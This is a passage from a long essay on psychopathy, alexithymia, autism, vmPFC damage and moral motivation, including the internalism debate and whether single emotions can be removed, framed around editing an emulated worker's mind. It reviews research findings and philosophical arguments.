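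Levy thinks the new test was easier for two reasons. It told prisoners that half of the list belonged in each category, which was a useful hint. Its instructions also changed the question, so a prisoner could answer by working out what most people would say, as an anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without personally condemning them. Levy adds that prisoners who scored higher on the emotional traits did worse, even though the total score made no difference, and thinks this reflects a lack of empathy.

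If Levy's objection is right, psychopathic people should give unusual answers about their own standards but ordinary ones about other people's. Gawronski and Ng describe an experiment that comes close to testing this. Some American online workers said whether they found various acts acceptable, and others said whether society would. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to moral norms whichever question they answered. So they seem to have different standards of their own, as Levy expected, but also to somewhat misjudge other people's.

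Psychopaths may also reason imperfectly about rules. In *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning*, imprisoned psychopaths solved puzzles about whether somebody might have broken a rule, and they had more trouble than similar prisoners when the rules concerned cheating or taking precautions. The claim that psychopaths know the rules perfectly well and simply ignore them therefore goes a little beyond the evidence.

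### Whether they judge differently

The best-known statement of that view is *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser. They gave 21 moral dilemmas, from the set that Koenigs and colleagues had used with vmPFC patients, to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital and to 35 healthy men. The psychopaths seemed emotionally flat because they had high checklist scores and, unlike everyone else, showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful test. Yet all the groups judged the dilemmas in much the same way, approving more readily of harm done at a distance, such as by flipping a switch, than of harm done by hand.

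With only 14 psychopaths, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming someone for the sake of others, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to say yes, but the answers varied too much to support a conclusion on their own. The second half of the title also goes beyond what the study measured, since nobody tested what the men cared about. The other offenders had also committed murder and sexual offences, so the psychopaths were not the only ones who gave good answers despite terrible conduct.

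Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 people and found a small correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. On average, someone one standard deviation higher in psychopathy gave answers only 0.14 standard deviations more abnormal. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41, where the more psychopathic people reasoned better, to 0.67. The average was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high.

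But the result is hard to interpret, because Marshall and colleagues had to count any approval of a sacrifice as abnormal, whatever the reason for it. The CNI model separates regard for consequences from regard for norms. Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies that used it and found that more psychopathic people were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15). Psychopaths who approve of a sacrifice are therefore very unlikely to be doing so for the greater good. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, found that weak regard for norms was particularly associated with the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy.

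Results also depend on how the question is worded. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among 102 students, psychopathic traits affected what they said they would do but not whether they judged it acceptable. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. In that study, psychopathy did affect answers to separate questions about causing emotional distress.

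All this is roughly what we would expect if psychopaths had learned most of the moral code as a set of facts. They do well when a question has a familiar answer and worse when they have to consult their own reaction. An employer who gave an emulated worker an ethics exam would mostly be testing its knowledge of the familiar answers.

### Empathy on request

Some researchers doubt that psychopaths lack emotions. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most experiments only show people pictures and record their responses. A weak response might mean that psychopaths can't respond, or that they weren't paying attention or saw no reason to try.

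A brain-imaging experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues supports this objection. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes how psychopathic offenders watched clips of someone's hand being hurt and later had the same things done to their own hands. When they simply watched, their brain activity overlapped much less with their response to their own pain than other people's did. When the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, they showed about as much overlap as other people.

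*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* found the opposite. Prisoners looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to somebody else. According to the review *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, those with stronger emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula. Both studies measured brain activity, which is only indirect evidence of sympathy and even less direct evidence of helping.

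The idea that attention is the problem has a longer history. *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (Blair, 2005) lists it among four rival theories, along with Blair's own. The psychologist Joseph Newman, its main proponent, argues that psychopaths focus so narrowly on a goal that they miss other things, including signs of danger or distress. In a 2010 experiment by his group, psychopathic prisoners had normal startle responses to a threat when their task made them attend to it, and appeared fearless only when they were attending to something else.

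If Newman is right, regular reminders to think about other people could make a callous worker behave better. But an instruction works only if someone gives it and the worker has some reason to follow it, and the experimenters supplied both. A con artist may be able to imagine a victim's feelings well and use that knowledge to choose the next lie.

### Callousness and self-control

The most complete evidence on planning and self-control in psychopathy is *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024), a meta-analysis of 50 studies with 5,694 people from 12 countries. It found small deficits in planning and in holding back automatic responses, but these were linked only to impulsive and antisocial traits. People with the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy had no deficit and sometimes did better than average.

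The tests in that meta-analysis mostly have clear right answers. On the Iowa gambling task, psychopathic inmates learned less than other inmates and kept choosing badly. This may come from weak learning about punishment, which Blair's theory also requires. Their problem is still much milder than EVR's.

A person can be callous and also a disciplined planner. An employer who tested candidates on output and copied the winner a million times would find such a person attractive. The tests would eliminate impulsive psychopaths early because their work would be erratic, but they wouldn't eliminate careful ones. Researchers know less about careful psychopaths because they often recruit psychopaths in prison, where the careful ones are probably rare.

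### Feelings without names

Alexithymia, from Greek words meaning "no words for feelings", varies by degree, as psychopathy does. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (Patil and Silani, 2014) describes the standard measure, the Toronto Alexithymia Scale. People rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 5, for a total between 20 and 100. Seven statements are about identifying feelings, such as not knowing whether one is sad or angry when upset. Five are about describing feelings to others, and eight are about preferring to think about outside events.

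The scale relies on people to report how well they know their own feelings, which is an obvious weakness. It also can't distinguish people who misread strong feelings from people who feel little. Patil and Silani's definition of alexithymia includes both groups.

Patil and Silani asked 331 Italian speakers to complete an alexithymia scale, an empathy questionnaire and two dilemmas online. In one dilemma, pushing a man off a footbridge to his death would save five people. In the other, flipping a switch would divert toxic fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. People with more alexithymia thought it more appropriate to push the man. Patil and Silani attribute this to lower empathic concern, the questionnaire's term for compassion.

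Other evidence also points to concern in particular. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave 1,339 people the footbridge dilemma and the standard trolley dilemma, in which one flips a switch. The table shows the average scores of people who approved both sacrifices, only flipping the switch, or neither. Each of the three empathy scores has a maximum of 28.

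| | Approved both (213 people) | Approved only the switch (606) | Approved neither (505) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 20.5 | 24.7 | 24.2 |
| Personal distress at others' suffering | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| Taking others' point of view | 20.5 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| Knowledge of right and wrong | 60.3 | 61.6 | 60.0 |

People who would push the man knew right from wrong as well as the others did. By their own account, they were also as good at seeing another person's point of view and as upset by other people's suffering. They differed only in feeling less warmth toward others. The same pattern appeared when 896 other people considered smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a hidden group. These are self-reports about hypothetical cases, but they agree with the hopeful conclusion of the compassion research that concern for people matters more than distress.

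Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let volunteers give up their own money to reduce the electric shocks that another person was due to receive. Volunteers with more alexithymia reported less distress at the person's pain and, according to Patil and Silani, were less motivated to relieve it at their own expense.

People with alexithymia paid less than others in this experiment, which rules out the possibility that they cared as much as anyone and simply failed to report it on the questionnaires. They may feel less for others, or they may have the feeling but be unable to use it because they can't recognise it. For example, someone who mistakes distress for indigestion can't be moved by it to help a stranger. Nobody has separated these explanations, so an editor can't use studies of alexithymia to judge whether blocking a worker's awareness of its feelings would be any safer than removing them.

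### Caring without reading people well

Autistic people provide the best test of whether someone needs typical empathy to be moral. They often have difficulty with cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what other people are thinking or feeling. Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, explain that their affective empathy, the tendency to respond to someone's feelings with an appropriate emotion, is on average normal or even high. Psychopaths tend to have the reverse combination. They can read people well enough to manipulate them, but other people's feelings don't affect them much.

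Greenberg and colleagues asked 307 autistic people and 415 others how much various considerations mattered to their moral judgments. The two groups gave equal weight to care, meaning caring for others and avoiding harm. Among the autistic people, those with more affective empathy gave care more weight, while cognitive empathy made no difference. Autistic people were more likely than others to rank fairness above care, and they gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathic people gave less weight than others to preventing harm.

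Greenberg and colleagues suggest that people can arrive at morality either by feeling for others or by working out consistent rules. Consistent with this, the autistic participants who most enjoyed analysing systems cared most about fairness. An accountant, for example, could uncover a pension fraud simply because they can't stand errors in the books.

All of these answers are about attitudes, but Yang Hu and colleagues (2021) tested conduct. They offered people money that would also benefit a cause the participants considered bad. Autistic participants turned down the money much more often than other participants did. This may have been partly rigidity, but they were giving up money to follow a moral rule.

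Alexithymia complicates the comparison because it is common in autistic people. A 2019 meta-analysis by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues found it in about 50% of autistic people, compared with 5% of others. Geoffrey Bird and other psychologists have argued that alexithymia causes many of the emotional difficulties people attribute to autism. In a 2016 study of autistic adults, Patil, Silani and colleagues found that alexithymia was associated with less concern for the victim and more approval of sacrifices, while autistic traits were associated with more personal distress and less approval. As a group, the autistic adults answered like everyone else.

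An employer who screened candidates for empathy by testing how well they read faces would reject many conscientious autistic people and pass a skilful manipulator. Watching whether candidates give something up for a person who can't repay them would be a much better test.

### Which absence matters

A lack of concern does more damage than a lack of fear or trouble identifying feelings. Psychopaths have plenty of feelings, such as anger and excitement, but these don't make them kind. S.M.'s kindness shows that a lack of fear doesn't make people cruel. Trouble identifying feelings falls somewhere in between. It goes with slightly less concern and generosity, but nothing like the record of harm that leads clinicians to use the Psychopathy Checklist.

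Alexithymia would cause a different problem for an emulated worker. Someone editing a suffering worker's mind would probably start by asking how it felt, and a worker with alexithymia might say that it was fine, or that its virtual stomach hurt. Its consent to an edit would also be less informed than it seemed. The employer would do better to look at what the worker avoided, how its sleep or work had changed, and whether it had stopped seeing its friends.

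Psychopathy and alexithymia are poor models of an ordinary adult whose concern for others an editor removed overnight. Psychopaths have other differences, such as weak fear, and decades of practice in appearing to care. The edited person would lack that practice, and colleagues might notice the change within a day.

The edited worker would also remember a life in which other people's pain had mattered. On Blair's theory, that experience would have made the thought of hurting someone unpleasant, and this should last for a while after the edit, much as people whose vmPFC is injured in adulthood still reject selfish harms. But what people learn from punishment tends to fade when the punishment stops. If the worker hurt a customer and the customer's distress no longer bothered it, it might harm someone again more readily. Nobody has tested this, and an employer who examined the worker only in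 its first week would probably find it as decent as before.

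## Whether a moral judgment can motivate without feeling

An emulated worker might still say that it is wrong to hurt a customer after an editor had removed its concern for customers. Philosophers disagree about whether the worker could mean it. Some hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong feels at least some pull against doing it, so a worker with no such pull would be saying the words without meaning them. Others hold that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no such pull.

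### Internalism and externalism

Internalists think a moral judgment brings with it some pull to act accordingly, and externalists deny this. The pull need not be strong enough to make the person act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* mentions someone who lies about prior commitments to get out of something. Internalists can accept that this person sincerely thought they ought to do it, as long as they felt some pull towards doing it. Most also allow exceptions for depression and weakness of will. They deny only that there could be an amoralist, a clear-headed, strong-willed person who sincerely judges acts right or wrong and never feels any pull.

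Michael Smith argues for internalism by pointing to how motives follow changes of mind. Suppose the emulated accountant believes that the pensioners agreed to a cut, and a colleague shows that they never did. We would expect the accountant to stop defending the firm and want to do something about the cut. For an internalist, this desire comes with judging the cut wrong. An externalist has to add a separate motive, such as a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith calls that standing desire a "fetish", because he thinks good people care about the pensioners and not just about rightness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Sigrun Svavarsdottir replies that a good person can care about both. A desire to be moral may lead someone to care about the pensioners, and that concern can then last on its own.

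### Hume and Kant

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and called it the "slave of the passions". Reasoning can show the accountant that a letter to the regulator would get the pensioners their money, but an accountant who doesn't want them to have it has no motive to send the letter.

Modern Humeans often argue that beliefs alone cannot motivate because beliefs and desires have different functions. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire moves a person to change it. If the pension fund is empty, the belief that it is full is mistaken, but the desire that it be full is not. If the Humeans are right, and moral judgments always motivate, as internalists hold, then moral judgments aren't beliefs. Some philosophers accept this conclusion and treat moral judgments as attitudes, closer to disapproval than to knowledge.

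Immanuel Kant thought that reason could supply a motive of its own. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man whose own sorrow has left him unmoved by other people's troubles, but who still helps them because it is his duty. The man's motive is respect for the moral law.

Hume and Kant both gave emotion a part in moral motivation, but neither thought it had to be intense. Hume's passions include calm ones, which people barely notice and mistake for reason. Kant called respect a feeling, though one that reason itself produces. So a worker with muted emotions might have moral motivation on Hume's account if it still wanted the right things, but a deep enough edit might remove the respect Kant described along with its other feelings.

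In a survey of the neuroscience summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols take a view closer to Hume's. They find that desire plays a large part in voluntary action and that belief alone doesn't seem to control moral behaviour. They also think the emotional system is closely linked to the system for voluntary action but distinct from it. An edit might therefore quiet emotions and leave desires intact, if the editor could tell them apart.

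### Roskies's argument

Roskies, a philosopher, thinks that patients with vmPFC damage refute internalism. She first made the case in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), and it runs roughly like this:

1. An interesting form of internalism has to cover everyone who can make moral judgments, and the motivation has to come from what a moral judgment is.
2. People who suffer vmPFC damage as adults make sincere moral judgments. They reason normally about moral questions and largely agree with healthy people.
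3. These patients lack the motivation. They often fail to act on their judgments, and they don't show the usual skin conductance response to emotional pictures.
4. So the interesting form of internalism is false.
5. An internalist can escape by saying that moral judgments motivate everyone who is practically rational. But if being practically rational means wanting to do what one judges best, this is true by definition. It is also as true of going to the dentist as of keeping a promise.
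6. So internalism is either false or trivial.

Most critics have attacked the second or third premise.

### Whether the patients mean what they say

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggest that the patients may only be reporting what other people call wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use of moral words. A criminal hoping for a shorter sentence uses them this way when he tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong".

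Michael Cholbi rejects that suggestion but still doubts that the patients have the moral beliefs they express. A person can work out what would follow if slavery were wrong without believing that it is wrong, and perhaps the patients are reasoning well from suppositions like this. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that these suppositions would never produce an answer to a plain question such as whether it is wrong to sell people, but the patients answer as others do. Cholbi would also have to explain how an injury turned beliefs they had held for decades into mere suppositions with the same content. Roskies points out that people with hippocampal damage struggle to form new memories, yet nobody doubts that they believe their old ones.

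Cholbi also argues that people can know their own moral beliefs only if they can recognise such beliefs in others, which the patients do badly. Roskies answers that the patients pass the standard test of understanding that someone else can hold a false belief, and that their trouble is with other people's emotions. Roskies adds that people can hold a belief they couldn't ascribe to anyone else. Pierre de Fermat, for example, could know that he believed his last theorem without having grounds to think that anyone else did.

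Cholbi's remaining argument is that beliefs show in conduct as well as in speech. Roskies thinks this is circular. If a moral belief must come with the usual motivation, Cholbi has assumed internalism to defend it. If the motivation is usually but not always present, the patients may be exceptions.

Roskies's argument is stronger than Kennett and Fine's, and a later experiment supports it. In it, Young's patients were unusually lenient towards a person who tried and failed to poison a friend. Someone repeating conventional opinion would have condemned the poisoner, so the patients were probably giving their own verdicts. But the result also weakens Roskies's second premise, because it means the patients' judgment isn't entirely normal.

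### Whether the motivation has gone

The third premise is weaker. Skin conductance measures arousal, and the gambling studies showed that it is a poor guide to what people will do. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (Leary, 2017) offers another explanation of the patients' conduct. On this account, they form weaker judgments than other people and so have weaker motives, but still have some. Kennett and Fine also think the patients have some motivation.

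The later experiments mostly support this. Lockwood's patients still squeezed the handle for a stranger, but less often and less hard. Moretto's patients paid back less than healthy players did, but far more than nothing. The questionnaire results in that study are awkward for Leary, though, because the patients endorsed returning favours about as strongly as healthy people did, even though they paid back less.

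Roskies conceded in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive because nobody had yet run the best tests. Lockwood's experiment comes closer, but the researchers didn't ask whether participants thought they *ought* to help, and a patient might have squeezed out of habit or politeness. Even the best test couldn't disprove internalism, because internalism requires only some motivation and no experiment can prove that a person has exactly none. The thesis may well survive for that reason, but motivation too weak to make someone write to the regulator wouldn't help the pensioners.

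### Judging one's own case

Kennett and Fine add that internalism is most plausible for the judgments a person makes on the spot about what to do. The patients' good answers mostly concern hypothetical cases. In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio recalls that EVR, whom he calls Elliot, proposed many sensible options for a social problem and then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Perhaps he could judge hypothetical cases but couldn't reach a judgment about what he himself should do.

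In *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency*, Gerrans and Kennett (2010) argue that making decisions depends on memory and imagination, because a person has to think of herself as someone with a past and a future. In *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency* (2017), they add that people have to "feel the future" as well as picture it, by sampling what each option would be like. They argue that people who lose this ability are less complete agents, to varying degrees.

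In their reply, *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* (2019), the philosophers Iskra Fileva and Jonathan Tresan say it is implausible that moral judgment requires moral agency. They agree that people often judge by projecting themselves into other times. One of their examples is Sally, who wonders whether her mother was wrong to keep her from her father after the divorce, and tries to remember what it was like to be his daughter.

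McCormick's findings on patients with hippocampal damage support Fileva and Tresan's view. Most of the patients didn't picture the scenes in the dilemmas, yet they firmly judged that harming was wrong. However, Gerrans and Kennett's theory fits EVR very well as an account of how people come to act. It also fits the finding that the effects of vmPFC damage vary in degree.

### What psychopaths have to do with it

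Psychopaths look like even better examples of amoralists, though sceptics have more evidence in their case that the moral judgments are defective. Sackris observes in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* that philosophers have cited psychopaths' supposed moral incapacity to support internalism and theories that base morality on emotion, and to argue both for and against rationalism, which bases morality on reasoning.

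Nichols cites psychopaths as evidence against moral rationalism. If moral judgment were a matter of reasoning, people with poor moral judgment should reason badly, but psychopaths seem to reason well enough and to lack feeling. He proposes that moral judgment combines a rule against certain acts with an emotional response that gives the rule its special force. In one of his experiments, people said that spitting in one's own water glass at a dinner party would be wrong even if the host allowed it. The act harms nobody, but it is disgusting, and people treated it much as they treat moral wrongs.

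Jesse Prinz holds that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes. Since emotions motivate, he argues, so do moral judgments, and internalism follows. He cites a survey, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about two marijuana smokers. One says smoking it is wrong but feels no guilt and doesn't disapprove of other smokers. The other says it isn't wrong but feels guilty and does disapprove. Most people thought only the one who felt guilty really believed it was wrong. But when Nichols described a psychopathic killer who says he knows hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, most people said he understood that it was wrong. Such surveys may be better evidence of how people use the word "believe" than of how minds work.

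Prinz also relies on experiments in which disgust made people judge more harshly, but later research has weakened this evidence. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) pooled the studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which vanished when they allowed for unpublished results. Several laboratories later repeated a study that Prinz co-wrote, in which a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher, and found no such effect.

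In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), Joshua May draws on results like Landy and Goodwin's to argue that moral judgment is mainly reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious. He also argues that moral beliefs can produce new desires. On his view, when psychopaths judge badly, it is partly because they learn and reason badly. Their trouble with rules about cheating slightly supports this explanation, but the meta-analysis of planning and self-control counts against it, because it found no deficit in those abilities associated with callous traits.

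Kennett, also a rationalist, argues that autistic people lack empathy but are often conscientious because they have a "reverence for reason", which psychopaths lack. Hu's autistic volunteers, who gave up money to avoid helping a bad cause, fit her account. But autistic people mostly have trouble reading others' feelings, not responding to them, so they are poor evidence that reason can motivate without emotion.

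Victor Kumar's reading is probably the most defensible. He argues that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent, so they aren't clear counterexamples to internalism. Much of this literature relies on Blair's test, which can't support a stronger conclusion, and Sackris doubts that the test picks out a distinct kind of judgment. Newer evidence also fits Kumar's view, since psychopathic people mostly give ordinary answers to moral questions but weigh moral norms less.

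### An accountant who still says the right things

Suppose an editor has removed the accountant's guilt and compassion, and the accountant still says that underpaying the pensioners is wrong. The theories make different predictions:

| View | What the verdict amounts to | What the accountant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion makes the judgment (Prinz) | A report of what others condemn | Judge familiar wrongs well and new kinds of harm oddly |
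| Reason can motivate (May, Kennett) | A real judgment | Report the fraud, if its reasoning is intact |
| Judgment and motive are separate (Roskies) | A real judgment | Nothing, unless some other motive points the same way |
| Weaker judgment, weaker motive (Leary) | A fainter judgment than before | Report the fraud if that is cheap |
| Agents must feel the future (Gerrans and Kennett) | A verdict, but hardly a decision | Advise others well and manage its own choices badly |

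Smith's internalism yields no firm prediction, because someone would first have to decide whether the edited accountant still counts as practically rational.

Judging by the vmPFC patients, the accountant would most likely act when doing so required little sacrifice. The patients' intact questionnaire answers suggest that Roskies is right about why. Her view is also the most useful to an employer, since a different motive could replace the missing one. A reward for reporting fraud might provide that motive, though a firm that committed the fraud is unlikely to offer one. Roskies also thinks that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, so an edit that disrupted the same mechanisms might leave the accountant unable to recognize a new kind of fraud as wrong.

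Some internalists would consider the accountant's past motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an aid worker who, after 20 years, still thinks she ought to help the poor but no longer feels moved to. On "deferred" internalism, hers is a real moral judgment because it once moved her, and the edited accountant's would be too. Tresan considers a version in which the community's motives matter instead. A single edited accountant among ordinary colleagues would then still make moral judgments. If the firm replaced all of them with edited copies, and the copies became a community of their own, they would eventually stop making moral judgments, even while using the same words.

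An employer could test some of this without settling the philosophical question. It could ask the edited copy and an unedited one to judge a fraud, then some days later let each come across a similar fraud that would have bad consequences for the copy that reports it. The unedited copy is needed for comparison because many accountants with normal emotions would also keep quiet.

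## Whether one emotion can be removed without changing others

Removing a person's guilt may also change their fear, tenderness or patience. How likely this is depends on how the brain produces emotions, which researchers disagree about. Some think each basic emotion has its own mechanism, which might be switched off separately. Others think the brain makes every emotion from the same ingredients, so there is no separate mechanism for guilt or fear to remove.

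### Separate systems or shared ingredients

The psychologist Paul Ekman popularised the idea of basic emotions. *Understanding Emotions* (Šimić, Tkalčić and colleagues, 2021) lists them as anger, fear, joy, sadness, disgust and surprise. They appear in the first six months of life, and people in different cultures recognise them from faces about equally well. If each emotion evolved to solve a different problem, as disgust keeps people from eating rotten food, each might have its own brain circuit.

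The best evidence comes from people who seem to have lost just one emotion, such as fear in S.M.'s case. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* (Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers, 2009) describes two patients with damage to the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, who couldn't feel disgust and had trouble recognising it in others. But the insula also helps people sense their own heart and stomach, and contributes to the unpleasantness of pain. It responds more strongly to disgusted faces in people who are easily upset by other people's distress. Switching off the insula to spare an emulated content moderator disgust at revolting pictures might therefore also weaken the moderator's sympathy for the people in them.

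The best-known constructionist, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, argues that the brain starts with a general sense of feeling good or bad, calm or worked up, and uses concepts learned from experience to interpret it. A pounding heart can become excitement at a party and fear in a dark street. A forerunner of this idea is Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer's experiment with 185 men, which Šimić and colleagues describe. The men thought they were getting a vitamin injection, but many got adrenaline. Some of those who didn't know what to expect from it became euphoric or angry, depending on how an actor in the room behaved. Those who knew what it would do mostly felt no particular emotion. Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo (1979) later failed to reproduce the euphoria, so the experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

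If Barrett is right, an editor could dull the general feeling, which would affect every emotion, or remove the concept of fear, which might leave the worker feeling dreadful without knowing why. But constructionism also makes some narrow edits look easier. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* points out that fears of heights, spiders and social encounters have different features. An editor might remove one without having to find anything they share.

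### Another reading of S.M.

In *Patient SM*, an online note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett argues that S.M. has not lost fear as such. She recognises fear in people's posture and screams. She has trouble recognising it in faces because she doesn't look at the eyes, and she does as well as anyone when researchers tell her to look at them. She avoids breaking the law because she might get into trouble, and avoids doctors and dentists because they have hurt her before. She says she feels worried, though she doesn't call it fear. Her brain also has abnormalities outside the amygdala, including in the vmPFC.

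Barrett adds that other people with the same disease, such as A.M., one of a pair of twins, show no change in fear-related behaviour. That claim is too strong, since the twins acted less anxiously than healthy women in at least one test.

The Martinos Center's *'It's All in the Eyes'* reports Barrett's conclusion that the amygdala is not necessary for fear and more likely alerts the rest of the brain to threats and rewards worth learning about. The argument is convincing about recognising fear but less so about feeling it. People may avoid a dentist because they remember the pain, not because they feel afraid, and Barrett infers that S.M. is afraid partly from what most Americans would feel in her place. If S.M. has ordinary fear, it is hard to explain why she felt none at gunpoint. But if the amygdala does help with learning in general, turning it down would impair a worker's learning as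 well as reduce fear. The South African women's failure to learn whom to trust suggests the same.

### Reacting to danger and feeling afraid

Joseph LeDoux argues that old circuits deep in the brain detect threats and make the body freeze or sweat, while the conscious feeling of fear also needs areas at the front of the brain. If he is right, an edit could stop the bodily reactions without removing the feeling, so an emulated worker might look calm while feeling terrified.

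*A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), gives this view some support. In a scanner, 67 people looked at pictures and rated their fear of each from 1 to 5. A program learned which pattern of activity across the whole brain went with higher ratings. In 20 new people, it always told high-fear pictures from low-fear ones when it used each person's average brain activity for each group of pictures. It did much worse with single pictures, where the correlation between predicted and reported fear was about 0.4.

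The pattern for felt fear differed from the pattern for unpleasant feelings in general and, as LeDoux would expect, from the pattern for a cue that people had learned to associate with a threat. However, the program needed data from both the cortex and deeper regions, including the amygdala, to predict fear accurately. Since the results are only correlations, they don't establish which regions an editor would have to change.

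Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, came closer to changing a feeling by itself. They blew puffs of air into people's eyes. People blinked at once, then kept their eyes partly closed, and said the puffs were unpleasant. Under the anaesthetic ketamine, at a dose that left them awake, they still blinked and noticed the puffs, but their eyes stayed closed less afterwards and most of the unpleasantness disappeared. Electrodes inside the brain recorded a fast, widespread signal followed by slower, persistent activity. Ketamine mainly suppressed the persistent activity.

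The same thing happened in mice, and after a series of puffs the mice were also less interested in a reward for a while. An unpleasant feeling may therefore affect choices unrelated to its cause. But ketamine also made the human participants feel detached from themselves and their surroundings, so even this experiment didn't remove one feeling without changing others.

### What brain scans can separate

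Brain scans have mostly counted against each emotion having its own brain region. *Dynamic fMRI networks of human emotion* (Janssen, Elvira and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier meta-analysis of more than 1,700 imaging experiments, which found five networks that differed in function, such as noticing what matters or interpreting it, rather than in which emotion they produced. In the paper's own experiment, 22 people watched happy, frightening and sad clips from *Forrest Gump*. The researchers found four networks, all of which were affected by the emotion of the clip. However, participants were judging the main character's emotions, so their own may have been weaker or different.

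Saarimäki, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, found something in between. They scanned 50 women during nearly two hours of film scenes that another group had rated for 46 emotions. Large areas of cortex responded similarly to many emotions, while deeper regions responded more specifically, so an edit deep in the brain might affect fewer emotions than one in the cortex. But Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed another study that had reported a brain pattern for each of 34 emotions, and could not find those patterns. Brain activity varied a great deal between people, as predicted by the theory of Barrett, who co-wrote the paper. An edit that an employer worked out on one worker should therefore transfer to copies of that person, but may not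 work on anyone else.

Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, had people follow gradual changes of emotion through a series of faces or phrases. The vmPFC seemed to represent emotion concepts on a single map, with axes for pleasantness and intensity. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* describes a brain pattern that tracks distress from heat, pressure, unpleasant pictures and harsh sounds alike. Weakening this pattern to relieve fear would probably relieve pain as well.

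An editor trying to make a worker less anxious in general would have even less evidence to work from. *The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions* reports that in samples of 338 and 424 people, neuroticism was not associated with any region, network or pattern of brain response to emotional pictures. Brain activity did predict one facet of neuroticism, vulnerability to stress, but only weakly (a correlation of about 0.2).

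These studies can't settle whether emotions are separable, because scanners are too coarse. Each point in a scan covers a cube of brain about three millimetres wide, with a huge number of neurons inside. As Bastiaansen and colleagues point out, two processes can activate the same cube while using different neurons. An emulation would let researchers look at individual neurons.

### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels almost no pain and very little anxiety, and she is cheerful. Hers is the closest known human case to the edit someone might choose to relieve suffering. Doctors in Inverness noticed her condition at 66, when she had surgery to remove an arthritic bone at the base of her thumb. Most patients need strong painkillers after this operation, but she took only paracetamol and rated her pain 0 out of 10.

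*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports, without naming her, that she had needed a new hip a year earlier. The joint was badly worn but had never hurt. She had broken a wrist and had teeth out without painkillers, and often noticed she was burning herself only when she smelled it. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored 0 out of 21 for anxiety and 0 out of 29 for depression on standard questionnaires. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

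The cause seems to be an unusual combination of two genetic variants. Both reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide naturally, and it acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than other people's, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son inherited only the rarer variant, and he feels less pain than most people but more than she does. Her mother and daughter don't have that variant and feel pain normally.

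The variants seem to affect more than pain and mood. Her wounds heal quickly, and she has long had memory lapses, such as losing a word mid-sentence or forgetting where she put her keys. Morphine made her vomit for two days. Mice with less FAAH activity also feel less pain and anxiety, heal faster and have trouble with short-term memory, so these differences probably share a cause.

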